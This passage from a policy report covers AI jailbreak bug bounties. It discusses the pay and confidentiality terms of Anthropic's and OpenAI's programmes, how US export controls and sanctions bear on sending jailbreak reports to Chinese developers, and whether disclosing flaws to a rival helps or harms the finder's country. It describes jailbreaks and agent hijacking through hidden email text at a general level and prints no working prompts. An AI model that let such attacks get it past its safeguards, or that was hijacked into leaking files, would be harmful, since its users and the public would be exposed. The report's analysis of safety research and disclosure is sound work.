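Companies also need a steady supply of new finders. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Programmes with twice as many finders received about 2.1 times as many valid reports, but each finder soon ran out of discoveries. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the chance of finding a *k*th bug by the total reward a finder would have earned by then. Within one programme, this product shrank as *k*^−0.45, so at the tenth bug it was about a third of its value at the first. Across all the programmes together, it grew slowly,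 as *k*^0.19. A finder therefore does better by moving to another programme than by staying with one company.

It is less certain that programmes take finders from each other. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng suspected reverse causation, since a month with many reports could encourage more companies to join, but that would tend to hide a loss of reports rather than create one. They found no statistically significant effect in their own data, which included private programmes.

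Sridhar and Ng's main result is a price elasticity of about 0.2, meaning that a 1% higher reward goes with about 0.2% more valid reports. They used more than 3,800 observations of HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020. In their model, a reward about 2.7 times as large went with roughly 0.8 more valid reports a month, and the median programme received four a month. At that elasticity, doubling the reward would bring only about 14% more reports.

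Sridhar and Ng concluded that finders mostly want things other than money, such as experience and reputation. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can run a cheap bounty. The two also admitted their estimate was probably too low, because they could not account for how serious each flaw was.

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward in one programme from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. They had data on 957 flaws from 487 finders and could separate the flaws by value.

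| Type of report | Monthly number before | Monthly number after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
| Exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 |

The elasticity for severe flaws was close to Sridhar and Ng's figure for all flaws. For exceptional reports it was more than five times as high, and for flaws in Google's most sensitive products it was 7.24. Those two estimates are based on a handful of reports a month and are very uncertain; the second could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. But Google's programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant increase in reports of any type of flaw, which makes coincidence less likely.

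After the raise, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them was unusually productive, and existing finders turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws while using Google's products and care little about the exact reward, while a minority treat the work as a major source of income. They also cite a 2023 survey in which bounty hunters ranked rewards among their strongest motives. This ranking is compatible with a low elasticity, because people can insist on being paid without working harder when the pay goes up.

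The rules for taking part in a bug bounty can matter as much as the rewards. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models a platform that makes participation harder, and finds that companies cannot easily win finders back by paying more. This result is theoretical, though the paper supports it with Sridhar and Ng's finding that higher bounties attract few extra reports. Google's experience suggests that higher pay might still win back the best finders.

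### What AI developers pay for jailbreaks

Paid programmes for jailbreaks are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, although Anthropic already ran a private, invitation-only one. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published that August, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

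Anthropic (2025) raised its maximum bounty to $25,000 in May 2025 for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2025) offered the same sum in July for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biological dangers without triggering its moderation system. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

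The odds of winning can be poor. In a public contest that Anthropic held in early 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That is an average of about $160 per participant for almost 900 chats each. In an earlier private test by Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. As with browser bounties, many people seem willing to work for very little, at least when a large prize is possible.

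In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for ways to hijack someone else's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns. Someone with a hijacking attack can therefore enter the public programme more easily than someone with a jailbreak that helps make a weapon can enter the private one.

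Both companies choose who may enter their weapons-risk bounties. OpenAI requires applicants to give their name, affiliation and experience, and to already have a ChatGPT account. It does not publish a list of eligible countries, but the account requirement is an obstacle in mainland China. Anthropic invited the "global community" to apply in 2024. However, the rules for its public security bounty, updated in May 2026, bar people in sanctioned countries, as its old disclosure policy did. That bounty does not cover jailbreaks, so a Chinese applicant to the weapons-risk programme would have to ask which rule applies.

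### Why a finder may not be able to tell a second developer

OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's weapons-risk programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. Neither restriction has a stated end date, unlike an ordinary embargo.

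Suppose a finder wins OpenAI's bounty with a jailbreak that also works on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek would need the prompt to reproduce the problem, but the prompt is now confidential. OpenAI could give permission to share it, though it has little commercial reason to help a competitor. The full agreements may contain exceptions, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is ambiguous whether sharing is forbidden. Few finders will want to risk a legal dispute with a large company to find out.

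The finder could avoid the problem by telling DeepSeek before joining the bounty. But in the GPT-5.5 programme OpenAI reserved its full reward for the first universal jailbreak, so the delay could cost the finder $25,000. Before submitting anything, a careful finder would ask for written permission to warn other developers.

Anthropic's other policies are much more open to sharing flaws with other companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked people who found a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. In its 2026 security bounty, it also promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services. Both policies mainly concern ordinary security bugs, so they do not clearly override the agreement that a jailbreak finder signs.

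Anthropic's unpaid Fable 5 cyber programme has no confidentiality agreement, so finders remain free to warn other developers. In the earlier formula, *B* is zero and *C* is unchanged. Anthropic's weapons-risk bounty roughly reverses this, because it pays finders but gives them little public credit, since they cannot publish.

### The argument over secrecy

Developers have good reason to want jailbreaks kept secret until they are fixed, because attackers could use a published one immediately. Some of Anthropic's bounties also tested safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic said it admitted people only by invitation so that it could answer them promptly.

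Weapons risks may justify stricter terms than cyber risks do. A software maker can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, but instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer repairs the model. This is a strong reason to keep the model's answers secret permanently, but a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed or to stop a finder from privately warning another developer.

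Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for a temporary embargo but argue that current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. They think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government's action over Fable 5 had pressured it, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. They quote Moussouris, who questions why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially with no guarantee of payment.

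Some finders have evidently reached the same conclusion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested in the work but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments cannot show how many people stay away. The model in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* predicts a similar loss of participants, but for software bounties.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let finders tell governments and other affected developers. These changes would remove most of the problem with little loss of safety. The exception for other developers would need to be explicit about whether it includes Chinese companies, since an American firm might otherwise read it as covering only its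 partners.

### Would anyone report to a rival for free?

Tencent pays foreigners for ordinary security bugs but does not accept jailbreaks. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai pays foreigners for jailbreaks either. Bounties are not new to Chinese companies. Sridhar and Ng mention an earlier study of Wooyun, a Chinese bounty platform that has since closed.

Some finders report without being paid. CERT/CC does not pay finders, but two people still reported the jailbreaks it published in 2025. Wiz and Wallarm reported their findings about DeepSeek and got publicity, which is valuable to a security company. For an academic, a publication may be enough.

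Sridhar and Ng found a low elasticity, but every programme in their sample paid cash, so their data cannot show whether most finders would work for nothing. They also studied software flaws, for which a finder can usually expect some acknowledgement, while someone who sends a jailbreak to a Chinese developer may get no reply.

Whether finders report or sell a jailbreak probably depends a good deal on how hard it was to find. Reporting an easy one, like the public jailbreak that FAR.AI reused against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes little more than an email. An expert who has spent several weeks on a jailbreak has more reason to want payment. If the best jailbreak finders behave like Google's best bounty hunters, they will go to whoever pays more. A Chinese developer that improves its safeguards may then receive fewer free reports just as each one becomes more valuable.

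Someone other than the developer could pay finders. The independent body proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave would reward them with money from participating companies, as well as alerting every affected developer. If no Chinese company contributed, the American companies would be paying to improve their competitors' models. They might still accept this for jailbreaks that also work on their own models, because they would need those reports anyway.

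### Would a government buyer draw jailbreaks away?

Developers are not the only buyers of jailbreaks. While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model. Governments also pay for testing. FAR.AI, for example, looks for weaknesses in released models on behalf of the EU's AI Office. But no government has publicly announced a policy of buying jailbreaks to keep them secret.

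Software offers some evidence that finders report fewer flaws when they can sell them profitably elsewhere. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, a large gap when the median was four. Criminals can easily make money from flaws in banks, so some finders may have sold them instead of reporting them. But banks spend heavily on security and may have had fewer flaws to find. The results also did not hold in all of Sridhar and Ng's tests.

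An intelligence agency would have less reason to buy most jailbreaks than an iPhone exploit. The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak at any time, and a skilled team can often find another within hours. Agencies would get more from attacks that hijack other people's AI agents, or from a rare jailbreak of a very capable model. These discoveries are also the most likely to come from experts who respond to price.

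A government could cheaply outbid developers for hard-to-find jailbreaks. The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, paid $200,000 for an iPhone exploit in 2018, four times OpenAI's current top reward for a jailbreak. An American agency seeking a hard-to-find attack on a Chinese model would face even less competition, because the developer probably offers nothing. The weak safeguards of many Chinese models limit this market for now, because an agency doesn't need to buy a jailbreak that its own staff can find quickly.

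Some finders would refuse a government's money, and Moussouris's account suggests that many specialists who sell to governments would never have entered a bounty. Developers could also make reporting more attractive without matching a government's price, by paying everyone who submits a valid report, answering quickly and letting finders publish once the flaw is fixed. A government that wanted to keep using a jailbreak could not let the finder publish it.

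## What do export controls and sanctions allow a finder to send?

An American can generally send a private vulnerability report to a Chinese company without a licence, unless the company is on a US trade blacklist called the Entity List. The US added Z.ai to that list in January 2025, with no exception for vulnerability reports, and came close to adding DeepSeek in June 2026. The export rules don't cover published information, so an American who finds a jailbreak in a Z.ai model may have a legal reason to publish it instead of warning the company. There appears to be no official ruling on how these rules apply to jailbreaks.

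### When an email is an export

The US Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". Technology roughly means the information someone needs to make, use or repair an item. Emailing a technical document from Boston to Hangzhou can therefore be an export, just as shipping a machine is.

Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. An American AI company could therefore export controlled details of a flaw to China by discussing them with a Chinese engineer in its California office.

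The regulations do not apply to published information, defined as information anyone may obtain and pass on. They also exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Most unpublished information that no specific control covers falls into a catch-all class called EAR99. Americans can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence, but they need one to send them to a company on the Entity List.

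### How vulnerability reports got an exemption

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for creating, delivering or directing "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Intrusion software is roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. A good bug report often explains how to exploit the flaw, so researchers feared they would need a licence to send one abroad.

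The United States proposed its own version in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). Many commenters warned that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. The government dropped the proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the group excluded from the controls technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. It also narrowed the controls on tools and exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

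The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, brought these changes into US law in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, and the bureau revised it that May. Sharing information counts as vulnerability disclosure under the rule only if the recipient is responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating the repair, and the finder is sharing the information to get the flaw fixed.

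According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), a researcher needs no authorisation to privately send an exploit to a foreign vendor, even if neither side plans to publish it. The cyber rule does not control the exploit, and the accompanying explanation is exempt when its purpose is repair. Under the same guidance, however, the Entity List and sanctions still apply.

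### Attack tools and government recipients

Some tools remain controlled, such as programs specially designed to deliver intrusion software and direct it once it is inside a computer. License Exception ACE is a standing permission to send these tools to most of the world. Its current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, allows an American to send one to a private company in China for vulnerability disclosure, but it generally does not allow exports to the Chinese government.

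"Government" here includes state research institutes and anyone acting on an agency's behalf. Utilities, transport companies and some arms suppliers also count if a government owns at least 25% of their voting shares. This ownership test does not list AI developers, so having a state investor would not automatically make one a government recipient.

The limits on government recipients may have a gap. Under the bureau's guidance, exports to such recipients in China need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) pointed out that the exemption for technology used to develop intrusion software does not depend on who receives it. The current regulation refers to that exemption in a note, which supports the firm's reading. A written report to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, might therefore not need a licence, but an attack tool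 would still need one.

Under China's two-day reporting rule, a private company may have to pass what it receives to a ministry. The bureau has considered a similar case, in which someone planning to train a company's security staff in a restricted country learned that officials of that country were expected to attend. The bureau said a licence was needed. China is in the same group of restricted countries, so an American who sends a controlled tool to a Chinese company, knowing that the ministry will get it, could also need a licence. An ordinary report is safer because it does not rely on License Exception ACE.

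The exception also does not apply if the sender has "reason to know" that someone will use the tool to break into systems without permission. It is unclear whether general evidence that Chinese intelligence can read company reports would meet that standard.

### The objections to the 2022 rule

One company, unnamed in the official notice but usually identified as Microsoft, objected to the licence requirement for people acting on a government's behalf. It argued that businesses would have to check researchers and bounty hunters for government ties before talking to them, which would discourage work across borders. The bureau agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement, because without it governments could obtain the tools through intermediaries.

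Others thought the definition of vulnerability disclosure was too narrow, because researchers often share information that is not about fixing one particular flaw. The bureau replied that much of this sharing was never controlled, including descriptions of attackers' methods and lists of products believed to be vulnerable.

The bureau's reply is convincing for a simple report to a developer, which its guidance clearly permits. The objections are stronger for longer collaborations. Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese university want to study general methods of attacking AI agents together. The university isn't responsible for repairing any product, and it may count as a government research institute. The laboratory would have to rely on the exemption for research meant for publication or ask a lawyer before sharing unpublished tools.

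### How the rules might classify a jailbreak

In its only answer about jailbreaking, the bureau says that a commercial tool specially designed to deliver phone jailbreaks could need a licence, unless the tool is publicly available. For AI models, a finder has to reason from the general rules, so the classifications below are legal opinion and not settled law.

| What the finder sends | Likely classification | Main doubt |
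|---|---|---|
| Success rates and the affected version | Not specifically controlled | Whether the details count as technology at all |
| The jailbreak prompt | EAR99, if the rules cover it | Whether a prompt counts as software or technology |
| An automated attack tool | EAR99 or a controlled cyber tool | Whether it is specially designed to deliver intrusion software |
| The model's harmful answers | Possibly controlled weapons technology | Whether the information is already public |
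| A proposed repair | Usually EAR99 | Whether it includes other controlled technology |

A prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question does not fit the definition of intrusion software well, because it gets past a safeguard but doesn't take data from a computer or make a program run an outsider's code. Agent hijacking fits better, because a hijacked agent may send out private files. But the rule does not control intrusion software itself, so even a hijacking prompt would probably be EAR99.

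The model answers a finder attaches as evidence could be a bigger legal risk than the prompt. Separate US controls cover technology for making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a jailbroken model gave useful, non-public instructions for making such weapons, sending the full transcript to China could violate those controls, even if a Chinese model wrote the instructions. A finder can avoid most of this risk by replacing the dangerous details with a description of what the model provided.

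A repair might consist of advice, examples for refusal training or a small classifier. These are usually ordinary software and technology. An American developer that wants to share part of its own advanced safeguards should check them separately, because the exemption for vulnerability disclosure lifts only the controls on cyber technology.

### Z.ai, Huawei and the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company now known as Z.ai, and nine related companies on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. It accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone sending them an item covered by the export regulations needs a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade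 Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

The licence requirement covers "all items", including EAR99. When Huawei was added to the list, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2019) explained that even basic American equipment that needs no licence for other buyers needs one for a listed company. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't help much with Z.ai, because it turns controlled cyber technology into EAR99, which an American can send without a licence to DeepSeek but not to Z.ai.

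Huawei has an exception that Z.ai lacks. The US government first gave it a temporary licence that covered vulnerability reports, support for existing networks and updates for existing phones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) let the other permissions expire but made the one for cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure permanent. The permanent exception covers information about flaws in items that Huawei owns, possesses or controls, according to White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*.

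Companies had told the bureau that cutting off security work with Huawei would leave American users exposed. The bureau agreed and concluded that the exception would further US national security. By some estimates, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment at the time. Z.ai had no comparable place in American networks when it was listed, which may explain why its notice did not mention vulnerability reports. But Americans can now download and run Z.ai's models, so the argument for Huawei's exception applies more strongly to Z.ai than it did then.

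A finder could argue that a short jailbreak report is not "technology" and needs no licence, whoever receives it. The Huawei exception weakens that argument, because the bureau would hardly have needed the exception if people could always send vulnerability information without a licence. No public case appears to settle the question. A finder who wants to write to Z.ai should get legal advice or ask the bureau first.

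The list also affects reports sent to the United States. Z.ai can tell Microsoft or a Linux maintainer about a flaw, because information arriving in the United States is not a US export. The American recipient can thank Z.ai and ask questions, but could need a licence to send back unpublished source code or a detailed analysis of the flaw. This makes it harder for the two sides to fix the flaw together.

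### Financial sanctions and bounties

The Entity List restricts what people send to a company. The Treasury Department's financial sanctions go much further. When the Treasury fully blocks a company, Americans need permission to pay it, take its money or provide it with services. Sanctions law exempts some existing publications, but a report written for a blocked company might count as a service. Z.ai's 2025 listing was an export restriction, not a financial sanction.

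| Developer's status | Private report | Receiving a bounty | Joint repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Generally no licence | Allowed | Generally allowed, with limits on controlled items |
| Entity List, with Huawei's exception | Allowed for flaws in the company's items | Not barred by the list | May need a licence beyond sharing information about the flaw |
| Entity List, without an exception | Probably needs a licence | Payment not barred, but the report may need a licence | Probably needs a licence |
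| Fully blocked by the Treasury | Risky without permission | Barred | Barred |

An American company can pay a Chinese finder unless financial sanctions cover the finder or the finder's employer. If the finder works for a company on an export-control list, the American company can accept the report but must be careful about the technical details in its reply.

Export controls are looser for joint work on general standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) allowed Americans to share some technology with companies on that list for standards work. A common format for reporting jailbreaks might qualify if a recognised standards process developed it, but fixing a particular Z.ai model would not.

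### Changes in 2026

As of the government's August 2026 update to its online regulations, the text of License Exception ACE had not changed since May 2022. The main change for finders has been uncertainty about which companies the lists will cover. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

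Zhipu's listing took effect the day it was published, with no public comment period. If the same happened to DeepSeek during a disclosure embargo, a finder who had already sent a report might need a licence to answer the company's questions. It would be sensible to include everything needed for a fix in the first message and to check the list again before sending each later one.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on a different list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). That list mainly affects defence contracts and does not itself stop anyone from reporting a flaw. Alibaba and Baidu reject the label, and Chinese companies fear that tougher sanctions could follow (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

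Another rule would extend the Entity List to affiliates that listed companies own, even if the list does not name them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If it then takes effect, finders will have to check who owns a developer as well as whether the developer itself is listed.

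In November the government also formally withdrew the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The withdrawal was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which otherwise deals with chips and data centres. Officials can still act suddenly against a single model, as they did with the Fable 5 order, which *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes as "unprecedented". China is also tightening its controls and will require registration before the export of some AI products, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

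### Do the rules encourage publication?

An American can legally report a DeepSeek jailbreak to the company in private because DeepSeek is unlisted, so the rules give no reason to publish it instead. The rules do give a reason to publish a Z.ai jailbreak, because Z.ai is listed. Emailing the company a working jailbreak may be illegal, but posting it publicly is outside the export regulations, even though Z.ai can read the post. The finder could apply for a licence, but officials would start from a presumption of refusal, and the jailbreak might be out of date before they answered.

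Instead of publishing the whole jailbreak, the finder could more safely publish its success rate and the kinds of harm it unlocks, without the prompt. Z.ai would learn that it had a problem, though perhaps not enough to fix it. The finder could also privately warn American companies that run Z.ai's open-weight models and can add their own filters, since telling a domestic company's American staff is not an export.

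Asking CERT/CC to pass on the report may not solve the problem, because CERT/CC would then be sending it to a listed company. A finder outside the US has more freedom, since US rules generally do not cover a report that someone in London, for example, writes without American technology.

A university team that plans to publish its research could also argue that it may send Z.ai an early copy, because research intended for publication can fall outside the regulations even before it appears. This argument depends on the team being free to publish, so a permanent confidentiality agreement, like those in some jailbreak bounties, would weaken it considerably, and even a long embargo might raise doubts.

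## Does repairing a rival's model help or harm the finder's country?

Repairing a Chinese chatbot's safeguards probably helps the United States. Criminals and terrorists who misuse the chatbot can harm Americans, while China's armed forces gain little from a model that refuses more requests. Keeping quiet about an attack makes more sense if it takes control of AI agents, because the Chinese government may use similar agents. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but nothing they have published extends it to flaws in models.

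### The case for telling the developer

Someone planning an attack in the United States can use a model built anywhere. If a Chinese chatbot helps a terrorist produce a pathogen, the disease can reach the United States as easily as China. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever companies build them, and lists dangerous biotechnology among the risks that may need international cooperation. Analysts made a similar point about terrorism in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

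One weakly guarded model also makes the safeguards on other models less useful. Suppose attackers can choose among five equally capable models, and four of them reliably refuse to help. They will use the fifth, so the safeguards on the other four protect hardly anyone until the fifth refuses too. The best Chinese open-weight models seem to trail the leading American ones by only months. American safeguards may therefore keep a dangerous ability from attackers for only that long, unless the Chinese models also refuse.

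Many people use Chinese models, but it is harder to show what criminals do with them. NIST reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, but a download count does not identify the users. FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always succeeded, but they show only what a criminal could get from the model. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He named no model, attacker or victim in the reported remarks.

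Bessent thought the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lead helps against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws first. It helps much less against a biological attack, because a better model can't quickly make people immune. Getting the Chinese model to refuse to help with a biological attack is more useful than having a stronger American model.

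A repair cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it will not stop everyone. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts to misuse a Chinese model, 60 of them through the company's own service. A repair that stops 80% of those 60 blocks 48 attempts. If three-quarters of the blocked attempts then succeed on a downloaded copy or another weakly protected model, the repair stops only 12. But the people who give up are likely to be the least skilled, and there may be many of them.

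A report is more useful if it reaches the developer before the model's parameters are released. A warning about Kimi K3, sent promptly, might have arrived in time. A later report can still help the developer improve its next model.

Chinese finders have the same reason to report flaws in American models. The best American models are more capable than the best Chinese ones, so a jailbreak of one may unlock more dangerous help. A researcher in Beijing who reports such a jailbreak to OpenAI also protects people in China.

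### The case for keeping quiet

Making a rival's technology safer can also make it more useful. RAND compares this to giving Chinese organisations "seatbelts and brakes", which could help them "drive faster and more dangerously". A company that controls its model better can sell it to banks, power companies and armies that would not have trusted it before. This could make China a stronger competitor. It could also lead China's army to start using a system that is somewhat safer but still unreliable, and a failure could start a crisis.

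Safety methods can also have other uses. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and RAND points out that this works as well for teaching Communist Party ideology as for teaching American values. A test of a model's hacking ability can help a developer train it to hack better.

China's many skilled researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway. RAND agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That argument is stronger for a new training method than for a jailbreak, which a skilled team can often find in a day.

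A secret flaw may also be useful to spies. If a Chinese ministry uses AI agents to read incoming documents, an American agency that can hijack those agents might make them copy files or sabotage a task. Reporting the flaw would end that access once the ministry installed the fix. The report might also prompt the ministry to search its records for earlier attacks, the problem Aitel and Tait raised about software flaws.

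In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The threats range from covert cyberattacks on training to strikes on data centres. A country that helps its rival repair weaknesses could become less able to carry out such a threat.

That argument is a good reason to keep some software flaws secret, such as one in the program that manages a Chinese training cluster. It applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak does not stop a company from training its next model.

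A report also reveals something about its sender. Suppose an American government laboratory uses an automated system to find a new hijacking attack and sends it to DeepSeek. The company, and any officials who see the report, could learn how the laboratory searches for flaws and use that knowledge to prepare other Chinese systems for similar attacks. The laboratory could hide most of this by sending one working example without explaining its method.

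These benefits go mainly to governments. If an academic in Boston keeps a hijacking attack secret, American intelligence gains nothing unless an agency hears about it, but everyone who uses the Chinese agent remains exposed, including any American companies that run it. A private finder who stays silent for patriotic reasons may therefore leave those users at risk without helping the finder's own country.

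### Chatbot safeguards and military reliability

Repairs differ, though people on both sides of this argument sometimes treat them as alike. A safeguard against misuse makes a model refuse members of the public who ask for help with a weapon. An army wants its own staff to get that help. If it runs a copy of an open-weight model, it can remove the refusals, so better refusals in the public version do little for its weapons.

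A military system is reliable if it does what its operators intend, even when an enemy tries to mislead it. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank is unreliable, but jailbreaking a chatbot would not reveal that flaw. Telling China how to correct the drone could make its army more effective. It could also save the people on the bus or prevent a crisis, so withholding even this kind of information is not always in America's interest.

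Agent hijacking is the hardest case because the same flaw can affect civilians and soldiers. If hidden text in an email can take over a shopper's AI assistant, the same trick in a captured document might take over an army's. A repair to the underlying model could protect both. Some jailbreak repairs could too, since training a model to resist manipulation by its users may help it resist manipulation by others.

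However, a repair made on DeepSeek's servers does not automatically reach an army that runs an old copy of the model on its own computers. American intelligence could keep exploiting that copy until the army updated it or heard about the flaw and took precautions. Disclosure may therefore hinder spies less than it first appears to, and it stops fewer criminals for the same reason.

### Four risks of working with a rival

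*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, helps to test both cases. It identifies four risks of cooperating on AI safety: the work could advance AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm.

They considered four kinds of work and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification (checking claims about AI systems) and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. They did not rate jailbreak reports, which most resemble evaluations because the finder shares the result of a test. The table applies their four risks to two kinds of report.

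| Risk | Jailbreak of a public chatbot | Way to hijack an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI abilities everywhere | Low: the developer mainly learns what to refuse | Low to moderate: people can trust safer agents with more work |
| Helping a rival catch up | Low: better safeguards may attract some customers | Moderate: government and military agents may become harder to attack |
| Exposing sensitive information | High with weapons details, low without them | Moderate: the attack may reveal the testers' methods |
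| Giving someone an opportunity to do harm | High if it also works on stronger American models | High if it also works on American agents |

Bucknall and colleagues worry that methods for drawing out a model's best performance could help a rival improve its own models. They cite the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt and significantly improved results on many tasks. Jailbreaks rarely have this effect. FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, did not make it more capable.

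A greater danger is that a report could reveal sensitive information. Suppose an American laboratory tells DeepSeek that DeepSeek's model gave eight correct steps and two wrong ones for making a nerve agent. By grading the answer, the laboratory has revealed weapons knowledge, even if everything else in its report came from the model's own output. It could safely tell DeepSeek that the model should have refused, without grading the answer.

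The opportunity for harm is the main reason to test American models, and warn their developers if necessary, before sending a jailbreak abroad.

Chinese companies have a different reason for caution. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed technology. If an American laboratory sent DeepSeek a ready-made filter, DeepSeek would have to check that nobody could secretly switch it off. The laboratory could publish the filter's code for anyone to inspect, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools. Or it could describe which requests the model should refuse and let DeepSeek build the filter itself.

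RAND advises American officials to avoid technical matters and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. That is sensible for joint research on how models work, but it seems too cautious for a single jailbreak report, which shows a developer that one safeguard fails and need not explain how American companies build theirs.

### The nuclear weapon locks

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. American officials had a selfish reason to help, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

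American officials did not reach the same result with China or Pakistan. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. Officials also feared that sharing would make Pakistan more confident about controlling its weapons and lead it to keep them closer to readiness, which could have raised the overall risk.

The precedent shows that a country can make itself safer by making an enemy's dangerous technology safer. It also supports sharing a general method while withholding details. American developers could, for example, explain how they train a classifier to recognise a type of attack without handing over the classifier.

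But a jailbreak report, unlike a lock design, explains how to get past a lock. The Soviet Union could not use the basic designs to detonate American weapons, whereas a Chinese recipient may be able to use a jailbreak on an American model. The nuclear precedent therefore supports sharing repairs more than sharing attacks.

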